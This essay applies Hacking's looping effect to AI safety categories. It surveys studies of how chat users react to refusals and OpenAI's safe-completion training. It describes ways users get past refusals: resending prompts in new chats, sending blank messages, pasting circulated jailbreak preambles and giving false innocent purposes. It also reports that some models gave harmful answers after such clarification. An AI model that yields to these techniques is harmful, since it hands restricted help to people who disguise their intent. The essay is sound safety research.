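# Looping effects in AI safety categories

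## Hacking's looping effect and how AI safety categories are made

A looping effect occurs when a classification changes the people it describes, and those changes force the classifiers to revise it. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) coined the term, and from 1983 onwards he collected cases, many of them from psychiatry. Companies that build AI chat systems also classify, sorting what people type into requests the system should answer and requests it should refuse or answer only in part. They do this using safety categories such as weapons, self-harm and break-ins. A safety category is a class of requests or outputs that a developer defines as harmful or restricted and that its models or filters treat differently. Users soon learn roughly which requests are refused, and some of them change what they type. It is less clear whether those changes ever lead developers to revise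 the categories, and deciding what would count as an answer requires a fairly exact reading of Hacking.

### Kinds that move when people name them

Hacking's starting point is that people act under descriptions. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) wrote that what people choose to do, and even what sort of person they can be, depends partly on the descriptions available to them. A science or a government office that introduces a new description therefore adds to the things a person can do or be. He called this "making up people", the title of an essay that began as a talk in 1983.

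Hacking's easiest case is multiple personality, which he retold in *Making Up People*, a short 2006 essay in the London Review of Books. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition in a handful of sensational patients. More unhappy people then started to show the symptoms doctors expected, and later stranger ones. The first patients had two or three personalities; within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger number to the standard set of symptoms, and therapists began to coax out more personalities as part of the treatment.

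The looping effect does not require the symptoms to be new. In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2007) separated two statements about multiple personality. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, which leads directly to a dispute about whether the illness is real. The second is that in 1985, but not in 1955, this was a way to be a person, to experience oneself and to deal with family, employers and counsellors. Hacking believed both, but he based the looping effect on the second, which sceptics and enthusiasts about the diagnosis can both accept.

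In the 1999 book, Hacking called such classifications interactive kinds. An interactive kind can influence the people it covers, so the classifiers may have to modify or replace it. An indifferent kind has no such influence: in Hacking's words, "calling a quark a quark makes no difference to the quark." The two differ in whether the things classified can be aware of the classification. The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected early on that disease microbes evolve resistance to our drugs, which looks very much like a loop between the microbe and our knowledge of it. Hacking replied that microbes adapt, but never because they know what anyone is doing to them.

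Each individual need not be aware of the classification, though. Schools once put children labeled "hyperactive" in rooms with bare walls, curtained windows and widely spaced desks, under a teacher in a plain black dress. The label affected those children through the room at least as much as through anything they heard about themselves. By 2007 Hacking had expanded this into a framework of five interacting elements: the classification, the people classified, the institutions that handle them, the expert and popular knowledge about them, and the experts who produce that knowledge. In his lecture that year, he also gave up the idea that interactive kinds form a well-defined class. He kept the ideas of interaction and looping, so "interactive kind" is best read as a convenient label for classifications whose members react to them.

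### Schizophrenia, twice round

Hacking uses schizophrenia as an example of a loop that goes round twice. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler introduced the name in 1908. Like Emil Kraepelin before him, he considered flat affect, a dulling of emotional expression, the most important sign. Hearing voices was common to many mental illnesses and so did little to establish the diagnosis. Bleuler therefore let his patients talk about their voices and paid little attention to them. On Hacking's account, this changed the patients. They no longer took pride in a voice as the voice of God or hid it from the doctor, and people with the diagnosis freely said that they heard voices. Just before the Second World War, another psychiatrist, Kurt Schneider, set out to make the concept operational by tying it to signs a doctor could check. He listed about twelve "First Rank Symptoms" and put auditory hallucinations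 at the top, because patients by then reported them. Many people whom Bleuler's hospital would never have diagnosed with schizophrenia now qualified for the diagnosis.

In the second round, schizophrenia went from being somewhat in fashion to being a diagnosis that people did not want. Flat affect returned, and the diagnostic manuals of the 1990s no longer treated hallucinations as key. Hacking's brief account leaves out what the patients did in the meantime. In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2018) adds that people who wanted to avoid the diagnosis stopped reporting voices, voices were no longer widespread among those who had it, and the experts played the symptom down.

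Hacking offers all this only as a conjecture, and he gives no count of how many patients reported voices in Bleuler's day or in Schneider's. A skeptic could tell much the same history without the loop. Perhaps Schneider simply wanted signs on which two doctors would agree, and doctors agree more easily on whether a patient reports a voice than on whether his feelings are flat. The definition and the patients would both still have changed, but neither change would have caused the other. The example also doesn't distinguish between patients hearing more voices and patients mentioning them more often. The same ambiguity arises with AI systems, where a person can change the wording of a request and keep its purpose.

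### Feedback that stops short of a loop

Laimann divides the loop into two phases. In the first, people react to a classification by changing their behaviour or characteristics, which sociologists of crime had long studied as labelling theory. Hacking added the second phase, in which people change so much that they no longer fit the criteria, and those in charge of the classification notice and decide that the mismatch is serious enough to call for a revision. The first phase can happen without the second, because those in charge may not notice the mismatch or may not mind it.

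The philosopher Jonathan Tsou presses this point hardest. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, calls the first phase on its own classificatory feedback, keeps "looping effects" for cases in which the classification has to change as well, and charges Hacking with running the two together. He reconstructs Hacking's reasoning in four steps:

1. People are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
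2. The classifications of the human sciences therefore change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover.
3. Experts must revise the classifications to keep up with those changes.
4. So the things that the human sciences classify are inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two steps and denies that the third follows from them. A diagnosis of depression will change how a person feels and acts. It does not follow that psychiatrists must rewrite the criteria for depression, such as persistent sadness, or that what they know about depressed people has become false. (Whether the fourth step holds, for AI categories in particular, is a separate dispute.)

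Tsou counts feedback as a true loop only if it uniformly changes a significant number of the people classified, in a way that forces the meaning of the classification (its criteria or the associated stereotype) to change too. If only some members change together, the result may just be a new subtype. He wants researchers to look for loops case by case instead of assuming them, and he accepts that they will find some, giving hysteria and multiple personality as examples.

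The uniformity condition matters most. If people react to a label in different ways, the average member of the class may look the same as before, and the old criteria will still fit about as well. A shared reaction moves the whole group relative to the criteria, but it may move the group towards them. Laimann points out that some feedback is stabilising, because people grow into the description and the classification then looks more accurate than it did at the start. This is an effect of classifying, but it gives nobody a reason to revise the classification.

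### From a written policy to a refusal

An AI safety category begins, like a diagnosis, with people writing a definition. The resemblance is weaker after that, because software does most of the applying. Questions about picking locks are a low-stakes example of a dual-use request, one whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Locksmiths, hobbyists, novelists and people who have lost their keys ask them, and presumably some burglars do too.

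The first step is to write a policy. Staff at the developer describe in a sentence or two the harm they want to prevent, in this example burglary, and then try to say which requests would contribute to it. They might allow explanations of how a pin-tumbler lock works and instruction in picking a practice lock, but forbid help with a particular door that the asker has no right to open. The system has no access to the door, the street or the asker's face, so even at this stage the rule has to rely on the text of the conversation rather than on the harm itself. The criterion is the working rule or trained filter used to decide whether a given request falls in the category, and it is always a stand-in for the harm.

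Next, staff, contractors or another AI model read a large number of requests, some real and some invented, and label each one as allowed or not allowed under the policy. "How do the pins in a lock work?" is easy to label, and "What is the fastest way through a back door while the owners are on holiday?" is nearly as easy. "I'm locked out of my shed and I have two hairpins" is harder, because the labeller has to take the user's word that the shed is theirs. When labellers disagree over cases like this, the policy staff may add a line to settle them. This is an ordinary revision, made before any member of the public has seen the rule or reacted to it.

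The developer then trains the model on examples of this kind. Commonly, the model first learns to imitate good responses, including good refusals. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and a grading system rewards the ones that fit the policy. The resulting tendency is spread across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the boundary from them as they could from a written policy. The boundary may also fall in odd places. If most of the refused examples happened to contain the word "break", the model may refuse to help someone whose key has broken off in her front door. This is an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The model can also make the opposite error and answer a request it should refuse. People can induce this error on purpose with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model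 to produce what its rules tell it to refuse.

Partly because training is imprecise, many developers add separate filters. A filter is another model, often a smaller one, that reads the incoming message, the outgoing answer or both. A simple filter gives a text *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose the shed question scores 0.55 and the holiday question 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, while 0.7 lets the shed question through, whether it comes from a locked-out owner or a burglar using the same pretext. No threshold removes this trade-off between blocking owners and helping burglars, so developers can only choose a balance or train a filter that separates the two groups better. Output filters behave somewhat differently from input filters because they score the model's answer, and a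 new pretext in the question need not change the instructions in that answer.

The last part is monitoring. After release, the developer can count how often each filter fires, review samples of conversations within its privacy rules, read complaints about needless refusals, and hire testers to attack the system. The findings feed the next revision, which may be a rewritten policy, a fresh batch of labels, another round of training or a new value of *t*. Moving a threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 can take minutes and leaves the written category as it was, but deciding that the asker's stated purpose should no longer count changes the category itself. Psychiatry took decades to move from Bleuler's emphasis to Schneider's list. A developer can revise a category far faster because it controls both the definition and the system that applies it.

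All five of Hacking's elements have counterparts here. The classification is the category, the people are the users, the institutions are the company and the forums where users compare notes, and the experts are policy writers and testers. The knowledge is both expert and popular, as Hacking described, and popular knowledge can influence behaviour even when it is wrong. If enough users believe that the word "locksmith" gets lock questions answered, many will claim to be locksmiths, whether or not the word affects the filter.

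### Requests are not people

An obvious difficulty is that Hacking wrote about kinds of people, whereas a request, such as a question about hairpins, cannot know how it has been categorized. Hacking remarks that it can make a difference to a Shetland pony whether the law counts ponies as horses, but the pony does not know the law, so "horse" remains an indifferent kind. By the same reasoning, categories of requests seem to be indifferent kinds too.

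But the person who writes a request does know the law, or has some idea of it. Hacking's wording leaves room for this, since he speaks of interactive kinds as kinds of people *and their behaviour*, and asking for something is behaviour. A person who types a question about locks to a system that sometimes refuses such questions can choose her words with the possible refusal in mind. The practice of asking thus reacts to the category through the people who engage in it. Hacking also allowed for reactions that reach the classified person through somebody else. Severely autistic children may grasp little of the diagnosis, yet he held that it interacts with them by way of their families. Laimann records his critics' complaint, made with some justice, that this conflicts with his insistence on awareness elsewhere. The tension is milder for safety categories, because the person who writes the request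 is usually well aware that the system might refuse it.

In 1999 Hacking briefly wondered whether people would one day become aware of how machines classify them. He set the question aside because the cases he was discussing, such as cyborgs, did not yet involve enough awareness. A refusal from an AI system makes a user quite aware of being classified, because she knows that her message was judged unacceptable, even if she has to guess which category it was put in and where that category's boundary lies.

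For most AI users, only Hacking's thinner idea of action under a description carries over, without the change in self-understanding that his patients went through. A woman who adds "it's my own shed" to her question has not become a new kind of person. Her reaction is tactical and may last a minute. The jailbreaker is probably the nearest thing to what Hacking called making up people. Nobody could get round a refusal until there were refusals, so the safety categories created both a new description and a new thing to do. By 2023, coaxing a chatbot past its rules had become a pastime with a name, shared techniques and some prestige, which it had not been in 2015.

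Automated attacks are a borderline case of the looping effect. A program that randomly alters a prompt until some version gets through resembles Douglas's microbes, because none of the prompts is aware of anything. But someone ran the program because the system had refused, and that person's knowledge of the refusal is enough for the case to count.

### The three-link test

Based on Tsou's conditions and Laimann's two phases, a full loop in a safety category would have three steps. First, people respond to the category. Then what falls under it changes, and finally the developer revises the category because of that change. Each step needs its own evidence.

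The evidence for the first link has to connect behaviour to the category. A record of the same person asking about hairpins, being refused, and then asking again with a shed in the story is good evidence. A comparison is better, either between people who were refused and similar people who were not, or between periods before and after the rule was introduced. People rephrase questions for many reasons, most often because the first answer was poor, so a log full of second attempts proves little without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. If this link holds and the others fail, the case is only one of classificatory feedback.

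The second link concerns the whole body of requests, and Tsou's demand for a uniform change in a significant number applies here. Suppose 5 in 100 lock questions mentioned being locked out before the developer brought in its rule, and 40 in 100 did a year later. The requests have moved in a common direction, and a filter trained on the earlier set will sort the later one badly. A researcher can establish this shift only by keeping the measure fixed, for instance by running the old filter, or using the same labellers with the same instructions, on samples from both dates. Otherwise, a change in the filter or the labelling could be mistaken for a change in the requests. Hacking describes the same problem in the statistics of autism, where published rates rose about tenfold while doctors were both watching more closely for the condition and widening its definition. People may have changed what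 they want or only how they phrase it. Either change satisfies the second link, since the criterion is applied to the text, but the two need different fixes.

The third link is the hardest to document, because a revision that follows a shift in requests may have another cause. Developers also rewrite rules because a law has changed, a new model can do more damage than the last one, a newspaper has printed an embarrassing refusal, or a better training method has turned up. Hacking's lecture includes an example of revision without a loop. When women averaged about 105 on early intelligence tests designed to have a mean of 100, the testers changed the questions until women averaged 100 as well. They did this to restore their norm, not because the women had reacted to anything. For a safety category, the best evidence is a dated change together with the developer's own statement that users had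 altered their behaviour and that the old criterion had stopped working as a result. Without that, a causal link is more likely, though not proven, if there are internal measurements from before the change or if the revision is aimed precisely at the new behaviour, such as a rule about unverified claims of ownership introduced soon after the shed requests multiplied.

The link requires that a revision took place. This is a little stricter than Tsou's requirement that the classification *must* change, because outsiders can sometimes find out what a company did but seldom what it needed to do. The record should also include how deep the change went, from a threshold up to the written definition, because a loop that only moves thresholds leaves the category itself unchanged. Hired testers complicate matters because they also respond to the category, and developers often revise it in light of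 their findings, so testers can complete a loop before the public uses the system. But they are paid to respond, and a revision based on their findings is evidence of what users might do, which is weaker than evidence of what users have done.

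## What users do after a refusal: evidence from public chat logs

The first link of the test needs evidence that people behave differently because a system refused them. Developers keep most of their records private, so researchers work mainly with two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a research website where visitors picked a model from a list. WildChat comes from a free chatbot running on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed to let the researchers publish what they typed. Unlike LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat includes timestamps and hashed IP addresses, which help to show when the same person came back.

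The sites behind LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat both attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, and WildChat may also have appealed to people who didn't want to make forbidden requests under their own names. The two main studies of refusals in these logs cover only English, and the newest model in either dates from April 2025. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many office workers would try again after a refusal from a late-2026 system. Refusals are also rare in the raw logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, so anyone studying them has to pick out the riskier conversations first.

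### The same prompt, refused and answered

Simply comparing how often users leave after a refusal and after an answer overstates the effect of refusals, because people who type risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chat model, continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked reduces the gap to about 3 points.

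*RAW* (short for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) allows for differences in wording by comparing conversations that contain the same prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. One request, for an invented episode of a children's cartoon, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Since the wording was identical, chance decided which users met a refusal, much as it would in a randomized experiment, but without anyone having to run one.

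For each conversation, *T* is 1 if the model's first response was a refusal and 0 otherwise. *Y* is 1 if the user then sent another message. *X* describes the opening prompt, using a numerical summary of its meaning and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev kept only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, since harmless prompts score almost zero. The quantity he wanted is

τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1],

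where *Y*(1) is what a user does after a refusal and *Y*(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. The average runs over the conversations the model actually refused.

No log contains both outcomes for one conversation, and exact duplicates are too scarce to rely on alone. Kireyev therefore trained one statistical model to predict from *X* how likely a user was to continue after an answer, and another to predict how likely the prompt was to be refused. The first model estimates the missing *Y*(0). Kireyev used the second to correct those estimates by giving extra weight to answered conversations whose prompts resemble the refused ones. For example, one of the nine users whose cartoon request was refused sent nothing more. The first model gave that user a 29% chance of continuing after an answer, so the conversation counts as evidence that refusals make users less likely to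 continue.

All this assumes that nothing outside *X* affects both the refusal and the user's persistence. A turn of phrase typical of practised jailbreakers could affect both, and the numerical summary might miss it. For six of the 13 main estimates, Kireyev calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven. The method also needs prompts that the model might have either refused or answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and did so so predictably that there were few similar answered prompts to compare them with. The strictest models are therefore the hardest to study, and Kireyev's estimates describe refusals near the boundary between refusing and answering.

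He applied the method to 15 models. Some appear in more than one set of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and conversation set, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "general" means an ordinary sample of WildChat, and "risky" means an extra sample of prompts that the moderation tool scored above the cutoff.

| Model | Conversations | Effect of refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
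|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
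| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS-Chat-1M | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals drove away a measurable share of users in the first seven rows, but the interval includes zero in the other six. Two of the seven rows are for GPT-4o. The same version of that model on the same website lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other, so the effect of a refusal evidently depends on who is asking as well as on the model. The apparent decline across the three GPT-4 releases is uncertain, because the intervals overlap heavily and each release had different users.

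The count of seven also depends a little on which AI judge labels the refusals. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different judge, the drop for Vicuna-13b shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. The other six drops remained significant, although he calculated their intervals less strictly the second time.

This is good evidence for the first link, but it only detects users leaving, and leaving doesn't change a request. It also counts users as lost if they close the conversation and try again in a new one. Others may go to a competitor. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimated from users' choices between pairs of models that strict moderation by the leading companies lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If users leave for those models, the mix of requests a strict developer receives would change even if nobody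 reworded anything.

### What people type when they stay

GPT-3.5-turbo has the only sizeable positive estimate, which would suggest that refusals made people keep talking, but it is not statistically significant. The conversations are far from independent, since 76% of them came from addresses that appear more than once. Treating them as independent would give a significant result, with an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 points. Allowing for the repeated addresses makes the margin of error more than six times as wide, and the interval then includes zero.

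Kireyev looked at what GPT-3.5-turbo users sent after a refusal. Of the messages with any text, 78% retried the refused request or escalated it, the same share as for all 13 combinations pooled. But blank messages made up 41% of what GPT-3.5-turbo users sent after a refusal, against at most 5.5% elsewhere. A blank message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the second response often contained what the first had withheld. The effect was also confined to short refusals, typically a line of boilerplate. When Kireyev compared only different users with one another, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval of −3.5 to 7.3. The surplus therefore seems to come from particular people who had learned to send blank messages, and he reasonably attributes it to them and not to the model.

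Across the 13 combinations, an AI judge sorted 2,651 non-empty messages that followed a refusal, and 1,987 that followed an answer:

| What the next message does | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Attempts a jailbreak or escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

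The 78% needs careful interpretation because, as the first row shows, people often build on their last request, and they do so more often after an answer than after a refusal. Jailbreaks and complaints distinguish the two columns, but Kireyev matched the two groups prompt by prompt only for his main estimates, not for these figures. People who meet refusals were probably more inclined to attempt jailbreaks from the start, which must account for some of the threefold difference in the second row.

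### Sending the same story prompt again

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) follow people from one conversation to the next. They took 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat and grouped those that shared much of their wording. Within each group they linked every prompt to the most similar earlier one, which produced 24,291 trees. Each tree starts with its earliest prompt, and each branch is a series of revisions. In 94.2% of the links, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. Story writers who want a new version usually open a new chat, so a good deal of what looks like leaving in Kireyev's data may be people starting again in another chat.

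The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the rest. Trees with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as the same users' other trees. Most of this difference remained among trees without a single refusal, where the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. These users seem to have revised at length because the subject interested them, so a researcher who treated every long series of revisions as a reaction to the rules would greatly overestimate the feedback.

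Resending the same prompt is a cleaner sign. After a refusal of a sensitive prompt, 17% of next prompts were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after a response that was not a refusal. The comparison is within each user, so the difference does not merely reflect some people being more persistent than others. The 8% is a useful baseline because people may well resend a prompt for other reasons, such as wanting a second version of a story. That leaves about 9 percentage points to attribute to the refusal.

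For the average user, around 36% of resends got past the refusal. Among people who tried both ways, 28% succeeded in a new conversation and 7% in the same one. Both rates can be below 36% because they come from a narrower group of users. New conversations probably work better because the model's earlier refusal is no longer in its context, though Deshmukh and colleagues did not test this. The same randomness that gave Kireyev his natural experiment means that a resent request can get a different response, so users can get past a refusal without knowing what caused it.

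A resend provides almost no evidence for the second link, though, because the text is the same and any filter that sorted it correctly before will do so again. A developer might respond by making refusals more consistent or by limiting repeated attempts, but neither would change the category.

Rewording is the reaction that bears on the second link, but no study of these logs seems to have measured it. Kireyev's largest class combines plain retries with rephrasings. Deshmukh and colleagues sorted some 166,000 edits by what they changed, including about 24,000 changes of wording, but their analysis of refusals counts resends, not edits. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), on training models from user conversations, has a class for repeated attempts, such as a user adding only the word "best" to a request for prompts, but does not separate out attempts that follow a refusal. It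 would not be hard to compare the edits people made after refusals with edits to similar prompts that the model had answered, and check whether the edits after refusals tended to change prompts in a common way, for instance by stating a purpose or using milder vocabulary.

### Jailbreaks that come first

Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the trees containing a jailbreak, the first one was in the root. They suggest that people usually start with jailbreaking rather than turn to it after a refusal. If so, users anticipate the category, which would be a stronger form of feedback than a reply to a single refusal.

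The way the researchers built the trees may inflate this number. Two prompts joined the same group only if their openings, up to about 300 words or word fragments, shared at least half of their distinct three-item sequences. Suppose the model refuses a plain 40-word request, and the user resubmits it with 200 words of jailbreak in front. The overlap is about a sixth, so the second attempt starts a new tree with the jailbreak in its root, even though it was a direct reaction to a refusal. Plain first attempts shorter than 20 words are also missing, because the researchers filtered them out. Nobody knows how often either happened, but both raise the figure.

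A user may also open a conversation with a jailbreak because they met refusals in an earlier one, for example while writing last week's story. Tang (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, similarly found that people who turn to chatbots for mental-health support have expectations about refusals before they meet one. WildChat's timestamps could show whether a regular visitor's first jailbreak came before or after their first refusal on any subject, though not if they had learned to jailbreak on another service.

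She may instead have copied it. Kireyev's examples include a family of role-play preambles with blanks for the characters' names, which had clearly circulated, and a prompt whose sender says the text came from the code-sharing site GitHub. Deshmukh and colleagues also found near-identical prompts under different addresses. They mention Discord groups and forums as possible sources, but thought it simpler to assume that one person had used several networks, so they merged such addresses into single users. Merging made sense for studying how people revise stories, but it can hide copying, because two strangers who used the same template are counted as one person.

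Pasting a template shows that a user expects refusals in general, but not that she knows where a category's boundary lies or that her request is near it. Researchers could check whether people put the same preamble before requests the model would have granted anyway. If they do, the preamble is more a habit than a judgement about the rules. Habit may matter more for looping, however, because Tsou's condition was a uniform change in a significant number of cases, and a thousand people who paste one text come closer to that than a thousand who each devise a disguise. Copied templates are also the easiest kind of change for a developer to notice. Neither study includes a count over time, which would show whether templates spread after a rule became stricter.

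### Clarification and disguise

Some people who reword a refused request are correcting a misunderstanding, while others are hiding their purpose. A locked-out owner and a burglar can both type "it's my own shed", and a chat log does not record which of them is lying. In Kireyev's scheme, an honest explanation and a good pretext would both count as rephrasing. The jailbreak class catches only attempts that are obvious from the text, and some of those will have come from people who wanted something as mild as a rude story.

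Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, dealt with this by simulating users. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each an innocent purpose, based on contexts that human annotators had checked. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media is taking a marketing course. An AI model then played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 chat models, following a script of moves. It could explain the purpose, ask again with that purpose in mind, or turn to a related topic. It could also protest, rephrase without adding anything, or give a filler reply ("I see, okay"). The researchers scored the answers against a checklist for each request, which listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed.

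Users got far more help from these models when they explained why they wanted it than when they argued. The first responses supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of what was on the checklists, depending on the model. In conversations where the user clarified the purpose at least once, the models eventually supplied 37.0% to 75.2%. Where the user only protested, rephrased or sent filler messages, the gains were between 4.6 and 19.9 points. In individual turns, explanations of purpose were associated with 16.4 points more useful information than the model's average, and protests and plain rephrasings with 7.1 points less.

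Clarification also came with more harmful responses. The researchers rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted the conversations in which any response reached 4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 7.9% after the first response to 12.2% with clarification. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Part of the increase arises because the worst response in a long conversation tends to be more harmful than the first. Qwen3-Next-80B's average score for the worst response rose by 2.4 points with clarification, but it also rose by 1.8 points without it. Still, the models differed greatly, and the most helpful were not always the least safe.

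Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the worry that clarifications could mask bad intentions, and say they control for it by using validated innocent purposes. That settles what the simulated users wanted. It does nothing about a real user who types the same sentence and is lying, since the model would have the same text to go on and would presumably respond in the same way. The benchmark therefore contains no dishonest users but gives a fair idea of how well dishonesty would pay. Formal models of gaming start from just such a payoff. How many people take advantage of it is a question for the real logs, and an AI playing a part cannot answer it. (Human raters found 82.1% of its messages natural, which is reassuring about the style and says nothing about how often people choose each move.)

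### From dislike to training

Users' reactions can also affect a model even if no one at the company studies them. Many developers collect votes between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict them. In a common version, the reward model gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B). Training adjusts these scores so that σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) matches how often people prefer A, where σ turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chat model to produce responses with high scores, which discourages refusals if voters dislike them.

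Users strongly dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' responses to their prompt and vote for one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time (ties account for much of the rest). Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model had given an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current data, won 16%. Voters penalised ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive. Unlike Kireyev, Pasch did not adjust for differences between prompts, so votes against refusals may partly reflect the kinds of request that attract them.

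Votes are a doubtful guide to whether a refusal was right. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a controlled study of how people judge chatbot responses, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, where safety was not involved. Their 599 participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with an admission that the system could not answer, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. A reward model trained on preferences like these would learn to discourage refusals largely regardless of whether they were justified.

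Conversations can supply a training signal even without votes. A developer who follows the approach of *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and treats a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction would count every retry after a justified refusal against the refusal, unless it made an exception. Praise can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports many cases in LMSYS-Chat-1M of people praising a model as part of a jailbreak, to encourage it towards harmful tasks.

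None of these studies traces a developer's training, so it is unknown how far any of this has loosened a real model's rules. Companies also train on safety examples that counter this pressure, and many now use AI judges in place of some human voters. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that such judges rate ethical refusals considerably more favourably than people do, which would weaken the pressure. Even if the pressure did loosen a model's rules, it would not complete a loop under the three-link test, because users would have changed the criterion through their opinion of its results without changing their requests.

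## OpenAI's change from judging intent to judging output

The third link of the test requires a revision, and OpenAI made a large one when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier ChatGPT models to judge whether a request looked harmful and then either answer in full or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely could, and scored its responses on their content. Rewording a refused request changes how it looks, so OpenAI may have adopted the new criterion in response to people who did this, though it may also have had other reasons.

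### One fireworks question, two answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the older practice of judging intent with two fireworks prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for lighting a charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, worked out the full answer. The second begins "Tell me how to", and o3 refused. The different treatment came entirely from the wording, which is the part of a prompt that a user can most easily change.

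Compliance-or-refusal training produces this result because it treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe. The model learns when to refuse but learns much less about what makes an answer dangerous. That works well enough for openly malicious requests. For a dual-use request, as with the lock questions, either label is wrong for some of the people who send it, so a developer must either have the model refuse everything on a sensitive subject such as virology or accept that it will give some dangerous answers.

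OpenAI's written policy on illicit behaviour likewise required the model to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled such a prompt. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for early models such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, which did not reason before answering, but too blunt for newer models that do.

### Multiplying help by safety

Safe-completion training has two stages. Both start from a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe in each safety category. In the first stage, engineers give a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant specification, tell the model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The engineers then train a new model on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules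 unaided.

OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, with an instruction to choose between complying and refusing. The new version has three options:

- answer directly if the request is harmless
- give general guidance without working details if the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- decline, with a short reason and a constructive alternative, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

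The second stage is reinforcement learning, and here the scoring changed most. For each response the model produces, one reward model gives a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else. The final reward is

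*r* = *h* × *s*.

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so a dangerous answer gets zero however useful it is, and so does a safe but useless refusal. If OpenAI had added them, each would have received 1. An informative refusal can still score well for indirect helpfulness.

The formula allows a model to trade some safety for helpfulness. A slightly unsafe answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 scores 0.54, more than the 0.50 for a completely safe answer with *h* = 0.5. How much this matters depends on how steeply the safety score falls for borderline content.

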